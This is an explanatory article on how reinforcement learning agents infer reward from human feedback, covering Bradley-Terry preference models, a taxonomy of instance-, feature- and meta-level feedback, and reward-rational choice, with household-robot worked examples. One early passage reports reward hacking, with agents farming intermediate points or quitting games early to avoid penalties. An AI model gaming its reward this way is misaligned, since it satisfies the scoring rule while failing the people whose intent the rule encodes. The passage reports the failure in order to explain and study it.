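# Human feedback to AI agents about instances, features and context

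## How does an agent learn a reward from what people tell it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot controller, a game player or a chatbot) improves by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, for what it does, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward. In the textbook setting, an engineer writes the rule that produces these numbers. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, so researchers try to infer it from how people react to the agent's behaviour or output. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of large language models use it to make their systems follow instructions, and roboticists use it to teach machines how their owners want things done.

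People can give an agent feedback at three levels. Suppose a household robot is tidying a living room. Its owner gives instance-level feedback when she judges one thing the robot did, such as "that last move gets two out of five". She gives feature-level feedback when she comments on a property that many arrangements of the room share, such as "I like the yellow tablecloth in summer". "My eyesight is poor, so I mix up small objects" is meta-level feedback. It neither praises nor blames anything, but it should change how the robot interprets her other answers. Both the robot example and the three levels come from a taxonomy that Metz, Lindner, Baur and El-Assady published in November 2024 and revised in February 2025. Most feedback collected in practice is instance-level, largely because a button or a slider is enough to collect it.

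What each remark can do for a learner depends on how the learner represents behaviour and reward, so that comes first.

### Behaviour as numbers

A state is a list of numbers, or vector, that describes the situation at one moment. For the robot, s = (s₁, …, s_N) might include its position in the room, the angle of its arm and the location of every cushion. An action is also a vector, a = (a₁, …, a_M), and might include the speed of each wheel and the force of the grip. A trajectory is a sequence of alternating states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H), such as one complete cleaning of the room. A segment is a continuous piece of a trajectory, such as the half minute spent dusting a shelf.

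A reward function R gives a number to each state and action. Adding these numbers up along a trajectory gives the return, and the sum usually counts later rewards for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected return.

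What the agent learns then depends on R, and hand-written versions of R can go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from earlier work. Some agents accumulate intermediate points and never reach the goal. Others quit a game early because staying in it risks a penalty. This behaviour scores well under the rule but does not do what the rule was intended to achieve, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

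In principle, a person could replace the rule and score every action live, but she would have to keep scoring throughout training, the agent would have to wait for each score, and people find it hard to score consistently. The usual solution is a reward model, an estimate of the reward function learned from a limited number of human reactions. It can then score behaviour that nobody has looked at, so the agent practises against the reward model while the person answers at her own pace.

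Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generic procedure as a loop. The system picks some stored behaviour, asks people about it, adds their answers to a dataset and refits the reward model. The agent then trains on the new estimate, which produces new behaviour to ask about. One drawback is that the reward keeps changing while the agent learns. People's time is also limited, so much of the research is about choosing questions worth asking.

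### From a choice to a reward model

The easiest reward model to understand is linear. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use it for robots:

r = w · Φ

Φ is a list of features of the trajectory, which can be any measurable properties, such as speed, noise or distance from a fragile object. w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In their version, the designer supplies the features in advance and the robot learns only the weights, which they scale so that the vector w has length at most 1.

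Suppose the tidying robot's reward depends on two features, the number of items it puts away and the minutes of loud noise it makes. If the owner's true weights are w = (0.6, −0.8), she likes a tidy room, but one minute of noise matters more to her than one item put away. In trajectory A, the robot puts away 5 items and makes 1 minute of noise, for a reward of 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2. In trajectory B, it puts away 6 items and makes 3 minutes of noise, for a reward of 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2. She should prefer A by a margin of 1.

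The robot does not know these weights. It can show her both clips and ask which she prefers, and it then needs some assumption about how her answer relates to the rewards. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better option wins with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it with a rationality coefficient β:

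P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

Dividing through by the numerator shows that P depends only on the difference between the two rewards: P = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))]. With the margin of 1 from the example and β = 1, the owner picks A about 73 per cent of the time. She picks it about 95 per cent of the time at β = 3, 55 per cent at β = 0.2, and 50 per cent at β = 0. As β grows without limit, her probability of picking A approaches 100 per cent.

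The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed errors give a close relative, the Thurstone model. In both models, mistakes become rare when the difference in value is large, which is plausible for errors of judgement but much less so for slips of the finger. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by assuming that the person follows the formula in 90 per cent of cases and answers at random in the rest. Under that assumption, even the strongest preference shows up in no more than 95 per cent of answers.

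To learn the weights, the agent uses the formula in reverse, working from the owner's answers back to the weights that best explain them. Suppose she picks A. The candidate weights (0.6, −0.8) gave that answer a probability of 73 per cent. Another candidate, (1, 0), describes someone who cares only about the number of items put away. It rates B higher by 1, so it gave A a probability of 27 per cent. Her answer therefore favours the first, noise-averse candidate by a factor of about 2.7. For each candidate, the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the answers in its dataset, and it looks for the weights that make this product largest. This method is called maximum likelihood.

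β affects how much each answer changes the learner's beliefs. If the owner presses the button for B by mistake, her true weights gave that answer a probability of 27 per cent under β = 1, but less than 5 per cent under β = 3. A learner that overestimates her reliability will therefore sharply lower its belief in her true weights after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this penalty on the true reward grows exponentially with the assumed β, and they advise choosing a low β when in doubt. They note that a lot of earlier work left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

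In general, comparisons alone can't determine β. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the learner can't tell a steady person with mild preferences from an erratic person with strong ones. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that estimating β requires some answers about a reward the learner already knows.

For a language model, the "trajectory" is a written answer, and there is usually no feature list to start from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers attach a small linear layer to a language model's final internal state, so that it outputs a single score instead of a next word. They then train the whole model to score the answers people preferred above the ones they rejected, using the same Bradley-Terry formula to turn score differences into probabilities. The model still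 has weights and features in a sense, but it learns both in training, and nobody has labelled them.

The linear picture still helps show how such a model fails. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the ideal score as a weighted sum over the dimensions of quality that matter. But training fits the weights to the whole dataset, which records which of two answers a person preferred and not why. If the preferred answers tend to be long and detailed, the weight on detail may go up everywhere, including on mathematics problems, where correctness is what matters.

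### From a click or a sentence to usable feedback

So far the person has only chosen between two clips. Metz and colleagues break the process into steps that also apply to ratings, spoken remarks, gestures and pauses.

It begins with a measurement, m, which is whatever the interface records. A translation function, written φ (no relation to the feature list Φ), turns the measurement into two things, a target and a feedback value:

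φ(m) → (target, value)

The target is what the feedback is about. It can range from one action in one state to everything the robot might ever do, as when the owner says she has no complaints. The value is a number if she judges one thing alone, and an order relation such as ">" if she compares several. The idea resembles the grounding functions of earlier work, which map a person's choice onto trajectories.

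Some measurements describe the circumstances of the feedback, such as who gave it, how long they took, what the screen showed, and how far the agent's training had progressed. The translation function maps these measurements to a context encoding, C. The learner can then fit separate reward models for different contexts, for instance one for each group of users, or a single reward model that takes C as an extra input.

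Suppose the robot's app plays clips A and B, and after nine seconds the owner presses the button under A. The measurement records the two clips, the button she pressed and the nine-second delay. Her preference is easy to translate. The target is the pair of clips and the value is "A > B", which goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. The delay is part of the context. It may mean that she found the choice hard, in which case her answer deserves less trust, or that a phone call interrupted her. The delay can be stored in the formalism, but whoever builds the system has to decide how to interpret it.

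A spoken sentence takes more processing than a thumbs-down. Suppose the owner says, "Bad dusting, you nearly hit the vases." The measurement is a sound recording with a time stamp. Software transcribes it, and a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text by its tone, maps the text to −1, 0 or +1, in this case −1. The system must also match the −1 to a segment of the robot's behavior, and a reasonable guess is the one in which the robot last held the duster. The result is the pair (dusting segment, −1), the same pair a thumbs-down on that clip would have produced.

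This translation leaves out the vases. Attaching the −1 to a feature, closeness to fragile objects, would have let the robot apply the remark to vacuuming or carrying a tray as well. So the level at which the learner receives the feedback depends on the words and, to a large extent, on the designer's choice of φ. Mistakes in translation are also hard to spot later. If the software picks the wrong segment, the reward model is trained on that segment as if the owner had meant it.

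The two cases also differ in who chose the subject. The app selected the clips from what Metz and colleagues call the target distribution, whereas the owner brought up the dusting herself, presumably because she thought it was worse than the rest. Her silence about everything else may then indicate mild approval, but a learner that treats unprompted remarks like survey answers will miss this.

Researchers disagree about whether natural language is implicit or explicit feedback. Metz and colleagues call it implicit because a statistical model has to interpret it before a learner can use it. Kaufmann and colleagues call it explicit because the speaker intends to give feedback.

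### Where the taxonomy comes from

Metz and colleagues developed their scheme by surveying 141 papers and revising their categories over several rounds, which included discussions among experts. The scheme has nine dimensions. Three concern the person: what she intends, whether she expresses it explicitly or implicitly, and whether she gives feedback unprompted or in answer to a query. Three concern the interface: whether she compares targets or evaluates one alone, whether the content is at the instance, feature or meta level, and whether it refers to behaviour she has observed or only imagined. The remaining three, which matter mostly for fitting the reward model, are the period the feedback applies to, the number of possible answers, and whether there are other sources of reward.

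These categories sort the literature, but the survey that proposes them cannot show that they predict how well an agent learns. The survey says that other ways of dividing the field may suit other purposes, and it calls for experiments with human subjects to test claims about the quality of different kinds of feedback.

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey partly agrees with the later taxonomy on content levels. The survey sorts feedback by six attributes, adapted from an earlier framework by Metz and co-workers. One of these, "abstraction", separates instances from features much as the taxonomy does, but it has no meta-level. It also assigns the level by what the person sees when she answers, whereas the taxonomy's formal definition assigns it by what the translation function delivers to the learner.

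## What separates feedback on instances, on features and on context?

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, split their definition of content level into three cases. In slightly tidied notation, they are:

- instance level: φ(m) = (T, v), where T consists of complete states and actions, s = (s₁, …, s_N) and a = (a₁, …, a_M)
- feature level: φ(m) = (T, v), where T is a set of individual components sᵢ and aⱼ
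- meta-level: φ(m) = C

As before, φ is the translation function, m the raw measurement, T the target, v the feedback value and C the context encoding.

Suppose the tidying robot describes each moment with eight state components and two action components, and s₄ is its distance from the nearest vase. If the owner gives a thumbs-down to one moment of dusting, T contains all ten numbers, and the −1 applies to them together. Most of them, such as the season and the colour of the tablecloth, have nothing to do with her complaint, but the robot can rule them out only with further feedback. If she says instead that the robot was too close to the vases, and the software translates this as a remark about a feature, T contains only s₄.

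"My eyesight is poor" produces neither a T nor a v. One way to recognize such a remark is to imagine that the robot receives no other feedback. The robot could learn something about what to avoid from a single thumbs-down, but under the definition, the remark about the owner's eyesight changes nothing until there are other answers to reinterpret.

### What does it mean to approve of a feature?

Feedback on features is more ambiguous than feedback on instances or context. If the software records something the owner said as the pair ({s₄}, +1), at least three quite different remarks could have produced that pair.

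She may have said, "Pay attention to how far you are from the vases." This feedback is about relevance. The distance affects the reward, so the learner should keep s₄ among the inputs to its reward model. She has not said whether more distance is better or worse.

Or she may have approved of one particular value of s₄ by saying, "Half a metre from the vases is the right distance."

Or she may have said, "An extra metre from the vases is worth as much to me as one more item put away." This remark is about weight, meaning how much the distance matters relative to other things she cares about.

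In the linear model r = w · Φ, the remark about relevance means that the weight on distance isn't zero, and the remark about weight means that this weight equals the weight on items put away. No weight on distance can represent the remark that half a metre is best, because a reward that is linear in distance can't peak at a middle value. The designer would have to add a feature, such as the gap between the actual distance and half a metre, and give it a negative weight.

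If the owner meant half a metre but the robot wrongly reads the +1 as a weight, the robot earns more reward the further it moves away, and it may never dust the shelf with the vases.

Metz and colleagues give examples of all these readings without separating them. Feature selection, where a person marks the inputs that matter, is about relevance. Their yellow tablecloth example is about value. In the appendix to their survey, they also classify as feature-level a 2018 method by Mindermann and colleagues that asks people to choose between candidate reward functions. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the candidates as understandable linear functions, so choosing one amounts to choosing a set of weights.

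Relevance fits the notation worst. Metz and colleagues require v to lie in the range of the reward function, but "this matters" is not an amount of reward. If a system stores 1 for "relevant" and 1 for "good" in the same place, nobody can tell them apart afterwards. A designer who wants to collect both needs separate fields.

### How many situations does one remark cover?

The value reading is the easiest to make precise. Its target is the set of all state-action pairs that have the same value, c, in component i:

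T = {(s, a) : sᵢ = c}

For a component that varies continuously, the condition can be a range, such as "closer than half a metre".

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the robot's ten components has two possible values. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pairs. The tablecloth is yellow in 512 of them, and in 256 the tablecloth is yellow and the season is summer. Each further condition halves the number. Once a remark fixes all ten components, one pair is left, and the remark is about an instance. On this reading, instance-level feedback is feature-level feedback with every component fixed. Metz and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they say only that feature-level targets "generally" do not correspond to single states or actions.

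A +1 is harder to interpret when it applies to 512 pairs at once. Most likely the owner means that a yellow tablecloth is better when everything else is equal, so for each of the 512 possible settings of the other nine components, she prefers the version with the yellow cloth. She can't mean that all 512 pairs are good, because in some of them the robot has just broken a vase. She could mean that situations with a yellow tablecloth are better on average, but whether that is true depends on how often each situation comes up.

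Read this way, her one sentence could replace up to 512 pairwise comparisons. Metz and colleagues suggest more cautiously that feature-level information might generalize more broadly than feedback on a single step, and so change the reward model more. But the learner will also apply what she said to any exceptions she forgot to mention.

The words "in summer" raise another problem. If the season is one of the robot's state components, they add a second condition. If it isn't, the robot can't check that condition, and the designer would have to store the season in C, as a fact about when the owner was speaking. The owner's sentence would then be partly feature-level and partly meta-level because of a decision about the robot's sensors.

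People also care about properties that aren't contained in any single component. Total minutes of noise is a property of a whole trajectory, and the distance from a vase may need to be calculated from two positions. The natural fix is to define the target as {τ : Φᵢ(τ) = c}, the set of all trajectories where feature Φᵢ has the value c. This works but goes beyond the definition as written, which refers only to features from the state or action space.

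### Length, purpose and comparison

Metz and colleagues required their nine dimensions to be orthogonal, which roughly means that they should not overlap. Content level is still easy to confuse with some of the others.

Temporal granularity is the length of behaviour that the feedback covers. If a trajectory is written as a table with a row for each time step and a column for each component, temporal granularity is the number of rows the feedback covers, while content level depends on whether it covers all the columns. A judgement of a half-second segment may cover only two or three rows, but it is still instance-level because it covers every column in those rows. "Keep away from the vases" covers one column in every row, so it is feature-level. An objection to the position of one robot joint at one moment covers a single cell and is also feature-level, even though it concerns a very short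 time.

The two dimensions overlap at one point. Metz and colleagues have a category of temporal granularity called "entire behaviour", for feedback that isn't tied to any particular moment. They write its target either as a set of components, as in the feature-level case, or as the set of all possible trajectories. "I have no complaints about your work" seems to target all possible trajectories. Those trajectories are complete, so the remark strictly meets the definition of instance-level feedback, even though the owner isn't judging any particular instance.

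People can evaluate features as well as describe them, and they can describe a feature by demonstrating instances. Metz and colleagues relate descriptive feedback to the feature level and say that the other established kinds are mostly instance-level. But "I don't like yellow" evaluates a feature, and "grip more gently" is an instruction about one component of an action. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss feature traces, in which a person demonstrates a movement that makes some property, such as the distance from a delicate object, steadily rise or fall. They classify these as descriptive and instance-level, since the person describes the feature by performing whole movements.

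Feedback at any level can judge one thing alone or compare several. The owner of the tidying robot could say any of the following:

| Level | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | "That last move gets two out of five." | "You dusted the shelf better today than yesterday." |
| Feature | "Loud noise is bad." | "I prefer yellow tablecloths to white ones." |
| Meta | "I can't tell small objects apart." | "I'm a better judge of cleaning than of cooking." |

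Feature-level comparisons are ambiguous because a feature target can mean different things. Comparing yellow with white involves two values of one feature, while "Quiet matters more to me than speed" compares the weights of two features. A learner needs to handle these two kinds of comparison differently.

The meta-level row stretches the definitions slightly, because Metz and colleagues define absolute and relative feedback by the number of targets, and meta-level feedback has no target. But people do make comparisons when they talk about themselves, and a system that asks which of two topics someone knows better could store the answer in C.

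### Some hard cases

Metz and colleagues classify fourteen established types of feedback in a summary table. They put ten at the instance level, including ratings, preferences and demonstrations. The four at the feature level are feature selection, feature saliency (marking the important parts of what the agent perceives), goal specification and goal preference. The table has no column for the meta-level, which they describe elsewhere as an emerging technique.

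Goal specifications can be feature-level or close to instance-level, depending on how much of the state they fix. "Put the books on the shelf" is feature-level because it fixes where the books are and leaves everything else open. If the owner instead shows the robot a photograph of the room and tells it to make everything look exactly like that, she fixes nearly every component she can see, and the target is close to a complete state. The summary table doesn't show this difference because it has one row for all goal specifications, which it classifies as feature-level. In the appendix, Metz and colleagues mark a system in which people supply images of successful intermediate states as both instance-level and feature-level, which seems right.

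A constraint such as "never carry a wet mop over the carpet" is an easier case. It fixes two components and prohibits every state-action pair where both conditions hold, so it doesn't need the qualifier "other things being equal" that the tablecloth example needed. Metz and colleagues list constraints as feature-level and apply this consistently to a 2020 warehouse-robot study by Wilde and colleagues, which appears twice in their appendix. Participants chose between routes drawn on a map, which counts as instance-level feedback, and marked zones where the robot should slow down or stay out, which counts as feature-level.

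Metz and colleagues classify gaze inconsistently. In the summary table, they put it at the instance level and cite a dataset of eye movements recorded while people played Atari games. In their discussion of content level, they cite the same dataset as a possible source of feature-level feedback, and in the appendix they mark gaze as feature-level only.

Under that definition, the type of feedback a gaze recording provides depends on how the designer uses it. If the software uses a glance to identify a region of the screen that matters, the output is a set of components, so the feedback is feature-level and indicates relevance. If it treats a long stare as a sign that something went wrong at that moment, the feedback is instance-level because it targets a complete state. If it uses wandering eyes to detect that the person has stopped concentrating, the output is context. I therefore doubt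 that feedback can be classified by input device alone.

Metz and colleagues make a similar but smaller slip about ratings. They write in the text that people do not give quantitative feedback at the instance level, but explain in brackets that ratings don't comment on particular features. They presumably meant the feature level, which would match their table.

A thumbs-down with a reason attached is harder to classify. If the owner presses the button and adds "too close to the vases", the software could record a −1 for the dusting segment and another −1 for being a short distance from the vases. A more cautious translation keeps the −1 on the segment and uses the reason only to mark which components explain it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Guan and colleagues, who asked people to mark the parts of an image that mattered for their judgement. The learner then treated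 the judgement as unaffected by random changes to the rest of the image. This extends the judgement to images that differ only in the unmarked parts, but it doesn't imply anything general about the marked parts.

The three-case formula doesn't cover an input that produces several outputs, although Metz and colleagues say elsewhere that unintentional feedback can yield a target, a value and context together. Mixed cases are also fairly common in their survey. Four of the five classification tables in the appendix contain about 108 entries in total, with some papers entered more than once. Roughly 88 entries are marked for the instance level and 35 for the feature level, including about 17 marked for both. The boundary between the two levels is even harder to draw for language models, because each word can count as an action.

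The summary table doesn't include thinking time, but Metz and colleagues say in their text that it can serve as meta-level feedback, for instance as a sign of how much the person knows. A slow answer might also mean that the two clips were almost equally good, which is information about reward. Whether context can carry such information is a separate question.

Remarks about the training process pose a different difficulty. When Metz and colleagues discuss whether feedback concerns observed or imagined behaviour, they treat a complaint about being tired as having an observed target, but under their definition of content level it has no target.

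### Other ways to divide the field

Other researchers have classified feedback differently, often because they had different questions. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons asked how much work different interactions demand of people. They described each interaction by four quantities: how much behaviour the person sees, how much she gives back, how many opportunities she has to intervene, and how many responses she can choose from.

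Types of feedback differ greatly in how many responses they allow. For a clip of ten steps, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows two responses. Marking each step as good or bad allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Demonstrating the ten steps, with four actions available at each, allows 4¹⁰, or about a million. Koppol and colleagues used these quantities to define four groups of feedback types: Showing (demonstrations), Categorizing (labels and rewards), Sorting (preferences and rankings) and Evaluating (corrections, or picking out the good and bad parts of a behaviour).

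For an agent that acts over time, all four groups are mostly instance-level, so this taxonomy makes distinctions that the three levels miss. These distinctions matter to the people giving the feedback. Koppol and colleagues had 144 online participants try the simplest version of each of the four interactions, half with a simulated lunar lander and half with captioned images. To measure mental load, the researchers asked participants to rate their effort and to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the assumption that busier people react more slowly.

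Evaluating was the most demanding and least usable interaction in both tasks, while Showing and Categorizing were the least demanding. The researchers had expected load to rise with the number of possible responses, but demonstrations and thumbs-up feedback were both among the easiest, even though demonstrations allow far more possibilities.

These results should not be read as a ranking of content levels, because Koppol and colleagues counted instance-level and feature-level feedback as the same type of interaction, Evaluating. In the lunar lander task, Evaluating meant using a slider to select the best part of a flight, which is instance-level because it picks out complete states. In the image task, it meant selecting the squares of a picture that best justified a caption, which is feature-level because it picks out components. Koppol and colleagues also did not test questions about general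 features or about the participants' own abilities as a way of teaching the agent.

An older classification, published by Cakmak and Thomaz in 2012, comes closer to content levels. It sorts the questions people ask while learning into requests for labels, requests for demonstrations and questions about features. Labels and demonstrations would both be instance-level in the later scheme, and the older one has no equivalent of the meta-level.

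Kaufmann and colleagues use the instance and feature levels but add an attribute called involvement, which records whether the person watches the behaviour, produces it or shares control with the agent. A thumbs-up and a demonstration can have the same target, but only the demonstration requires the person to be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues also distinguish people who are trying to teach from people who are pursuing their own goals. Someone who hits the emergency stop to save a vase may not be trying to train the robot, and a learner that treats the stop as teaching could misinterpret it.

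The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also includes feedback that doesn't fit naturally into the three-case definition. In a similarity query, a person decides which of two alternative trajectories is more like a given one. The targets are usually complete trajectories, as at the instance level, but the answer doesn't indicate which of them is good. It isn't context either, because it describes the behaviour and not the person or the interface. The survey puts such queries in a separate class, for feedback that helps the learner build a better representation before it learns any reward. The three-case definition would need another kind of feedback value, for similarity, to include them.

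*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the original taxonomy, suggests that feedback types used together might inform one another, or might each bring biases of their own. But types don't correspond one-to-one with levels. A goal can fix one component or all of them, and a glance can be translated into feedback on a feature, an instance or context. Using results about types to compare levels therefore requires checking what the translation function produced in each experiment.

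## What does a judgement of a whole trajectory tell the learner?

Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections usually target whole trajectories, but the learner receives them in different forms. A rating is a number, a comparison is a click, and a correction may be a push on the robot's arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can turn many kinds of feedback into evidence about reward. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice and ask what else the person could have chosen.

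### Feedback as a choice

The formalism has three parts. The choice set, C, contains the options the person had. The grounding function, ψ, maps each option to a trajectory, because clicks and pushes have no reward of their own. The third part is a noisily rational person, who is more likely to choose an option if its trajectory has a higher reward:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

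The sum runs over every option c′ in C. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and β plays the same role as before. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by imagining a person who settles for good enough, so that her choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall, and the formula describes the one with maximum entropy, which requires no other assumptions about her. β is smaller when the shortfall is larger.

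The learner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the person's choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to 1. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must have at least as much reward as every alternative.

The target and value from the previous sections don't include these alternatives, which can change what an answer means. If both clips show the robot breaking a vase, the owner's choice of one isn't praise for what the robot did in it.

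### What the options are

In the table below, g(τ) is short for exp(β r(τ)), and τ_R is the trajectory the robot performed or was about to perform. The last column gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's choice under a candidate reward function.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, τ₁ preferred | τ₁ or τ₂ | The clip itself | g(τ₁) / [g(τ₁) + g(τ₂)] |
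| Demonstration of τ_D | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself | g(τ_D) / Σ g(τ), over all trajectories |
| Correction by a push | Every possible push | τ_R, bent to fit the push | g(τ_R bent by her push) / Σ g(τ_R bent by each possible push) |
| Improved version, τ⁺ | τ⁺ or τ_R | The trajectory itself | g(τ⁺) / [g(τ⁺) + g(τ_R)] |
| Emergency stop | Stop, or do nothing | Standing still from then on (τ_stop), or τ_R | g(τ_stop) / [g(τ_stop) + g(τ_R)] |
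| Thumbs-up | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | τ_R, or the trajectory she expected (τ_E) | g(τ_R) / [g(τ_R) + g(τ_E)] |

A demonstration, unlike a comparison, comes with no list of options, so the learner assumes that the person could have performed any trajectory and picked one close to the best. A single demonstration therefore counts as a preference for that trajectory over a huge number of alternatives. Researchers call learning from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning.

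When the choice set is not listed, the learner may assume the wrong one. Suppose the owner carries glasses to the kitchen one at a time because she has a sore wrist. A learner that assumes she could have carried four at once will conclude that she prefers to carry one at a time.

The learner also assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes this assumption by using several imperfect demonstrators. It allows each to fall short of the best behaviour by a bounded amount and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of them.

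A push moves the robot's arm at one moment, so the learner has to infer how the rest of the movement should change. Jeon and colleagues use a method from earlier robotics work to find the trajectory that passes through the new position, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. The method measures closeness so that neighbouring points on the trajectory move together, which turns a nudge away from a vase into a smooth detour around it.

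Other researchers, including Metz and colleagues in their 2025 paper on multiple feedback types, use "correction" for the simpler case in the table's fourth row, where the person supplies a better trajectory and the learner compares it only with the original. Metz and colleagues also train on demonstrations as comparisons, treating each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. In their experiments, this worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect behaviour.

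Each row gives a likelihood for the same reward function, so a learner can combine feedback types by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type. This requires the answers to be independent given the reward. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from several feedback types this way and doesn't need the balance between them to be set by hand.

Jeon and colleagues add that the person's choice of feedback type is also evidence. An owner who hits the emergency stop when she could have nudged the arm presumably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough. They call this "meta-choice", but it isn't meta-level feedback in the taxonomy's sense, because it carries information about the reward itself.

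### Ratings are harder to fit in

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did compared with what they expected. This is why the thumbs-down in the table stands for the trajectory the person expected. A simple learner would instead treat a thumbs-up as a reward of +1.

Suppose β = 1 and the robot's cleaning has a reward of 1.2. If the owner expected a reward of 2.2, the probability that she gives a thumbs-up is 27 per cent. If she expected 0.2, it is 73 per cent. The robot can't observe what she expected, so it has to guess.

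Ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 cause another problem. Metz and colleagues place them in the same formalism and ground every rating of a clip to that clip. All ten options then have the same reward, so the choice formula gives each a probability of 10 per cent whatever the reward function is, and the learner would learn nothing from a rating.

Metz and colleagues therefore add a separate constraint that the clip's reward equals its rating. In training, they minimize the squared difference between the rating and the sum of the rewards predicted for the clip's steps. If the owner rates a clip 8 and the predicted rewards sum to 6.5, the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25.

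Using ratings as numbers treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which people may not intend. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) instead treats labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" as ordered categories. The paper reports that its method matched or outperformed existing rating-based and preference-based methods on simulated robot tasks, with both human and simulated ratings.

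Comparisons can also record more than which option is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses answers on a scale from −K to K to record how much better one response is than the other. People can instead rank several candidates. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining candidate. According to the survey, rankings carry more information than pairs but take people more work to give.

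Some developers convert numerical ratings into pairs before training because they think pairs produce a better reward model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds no consistent benefit from this in earlier work. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 tests on Atari games, for instance, neither training on preferences nor predicting numerical returns was reliably better.

### What one comparison rules out

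In the linear model, r = w · Φ, preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 means that

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) > 0

The weights that satisfy this condition form a half-space. They are all the points on one side of the plane that passes through the origin at right angles to Φ₁ − Φ₂.

In the first section's example, the features (items put away, minutes of noise) were (5, 1) for clip A and (6, 3) for clip B. A minus B is (−1, −2), so an owner who prefers A must have weights with −w₁ − 2w₂ > 0. Her true weights, (0.6, −0.8), satisfy this, since −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. But so do the weights (−1, 0), which describe someone who wants the room left untidy. If the learner starts with every weight vector of length at most 1, the first answer rules out exactly half of them. Each further comparison adds another boundary through the origin, and the remaining weights form a narrowing wedge.

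When answers are noisy, the learner lowers its belief in weights it would otherwise rule out. Suppose the robot is clearing glasses from a table, and each trajectory has three features that are either 1 or 0: care, speed and quiet. In trajectory 1 the robot is careful, slow and quiet, which gives (1, 0, 1). In trajectory 2 it is careless, fast and loud, which gives (0, 1, 0).

The robot considers three hypotheses about its owner: she cares only about the glasses, only about speed, or only about quiet. It gives each a prior probability of 1/3 and assumes β = 2. She then says she prefers trajectory 1.

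| She cares only about | Weights | Probability of preferring trajectory 1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses | (1, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Speed | (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Quiet | (0, 0, 1) | 0.881 | 0.468 |

If she cares about the glasses, trajectory 1 has a reward of 1 and trajectory 2 has a reward of 0, so the probability that she prefers trajectory 1 is 1 / [1 + exp(−2)] = 0.881. The probability is the same if she cares about quiet. If she cares about speed, the rewards swap and the probability is 0.119. Multiplying each probability by the prior, 1/3, and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.627, gives the posterior.

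Her answer makes speed unlikely but doesn't distinguish the glasses from quiet. If the robot kept showing her the same pair and she kept preferring trajectory 1, the probabilities would approach 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

A different pair of clips could separate them. Suppose the robot shows one clip in which it is careful but loud, (1, 0, 0), and another in which it is careless but quiet, (0, 0, 1). If she prefers the first, the probability that she cares about the glasses rises to 0.825 and the probability that she cares about quiet falls to 0.112. She could also tell the robot that she cares about the glasses, which would be feature-level feedback.

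However, the robot may not be able to produce such a pair. If it can only be careful by moving slowly, and moving slowly is always quiet, care and quiet take the same value in every clip. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the same difference in reward for every possible pair, so the learner cannot distinguish them with any number of comparisons, whatever the value of β.

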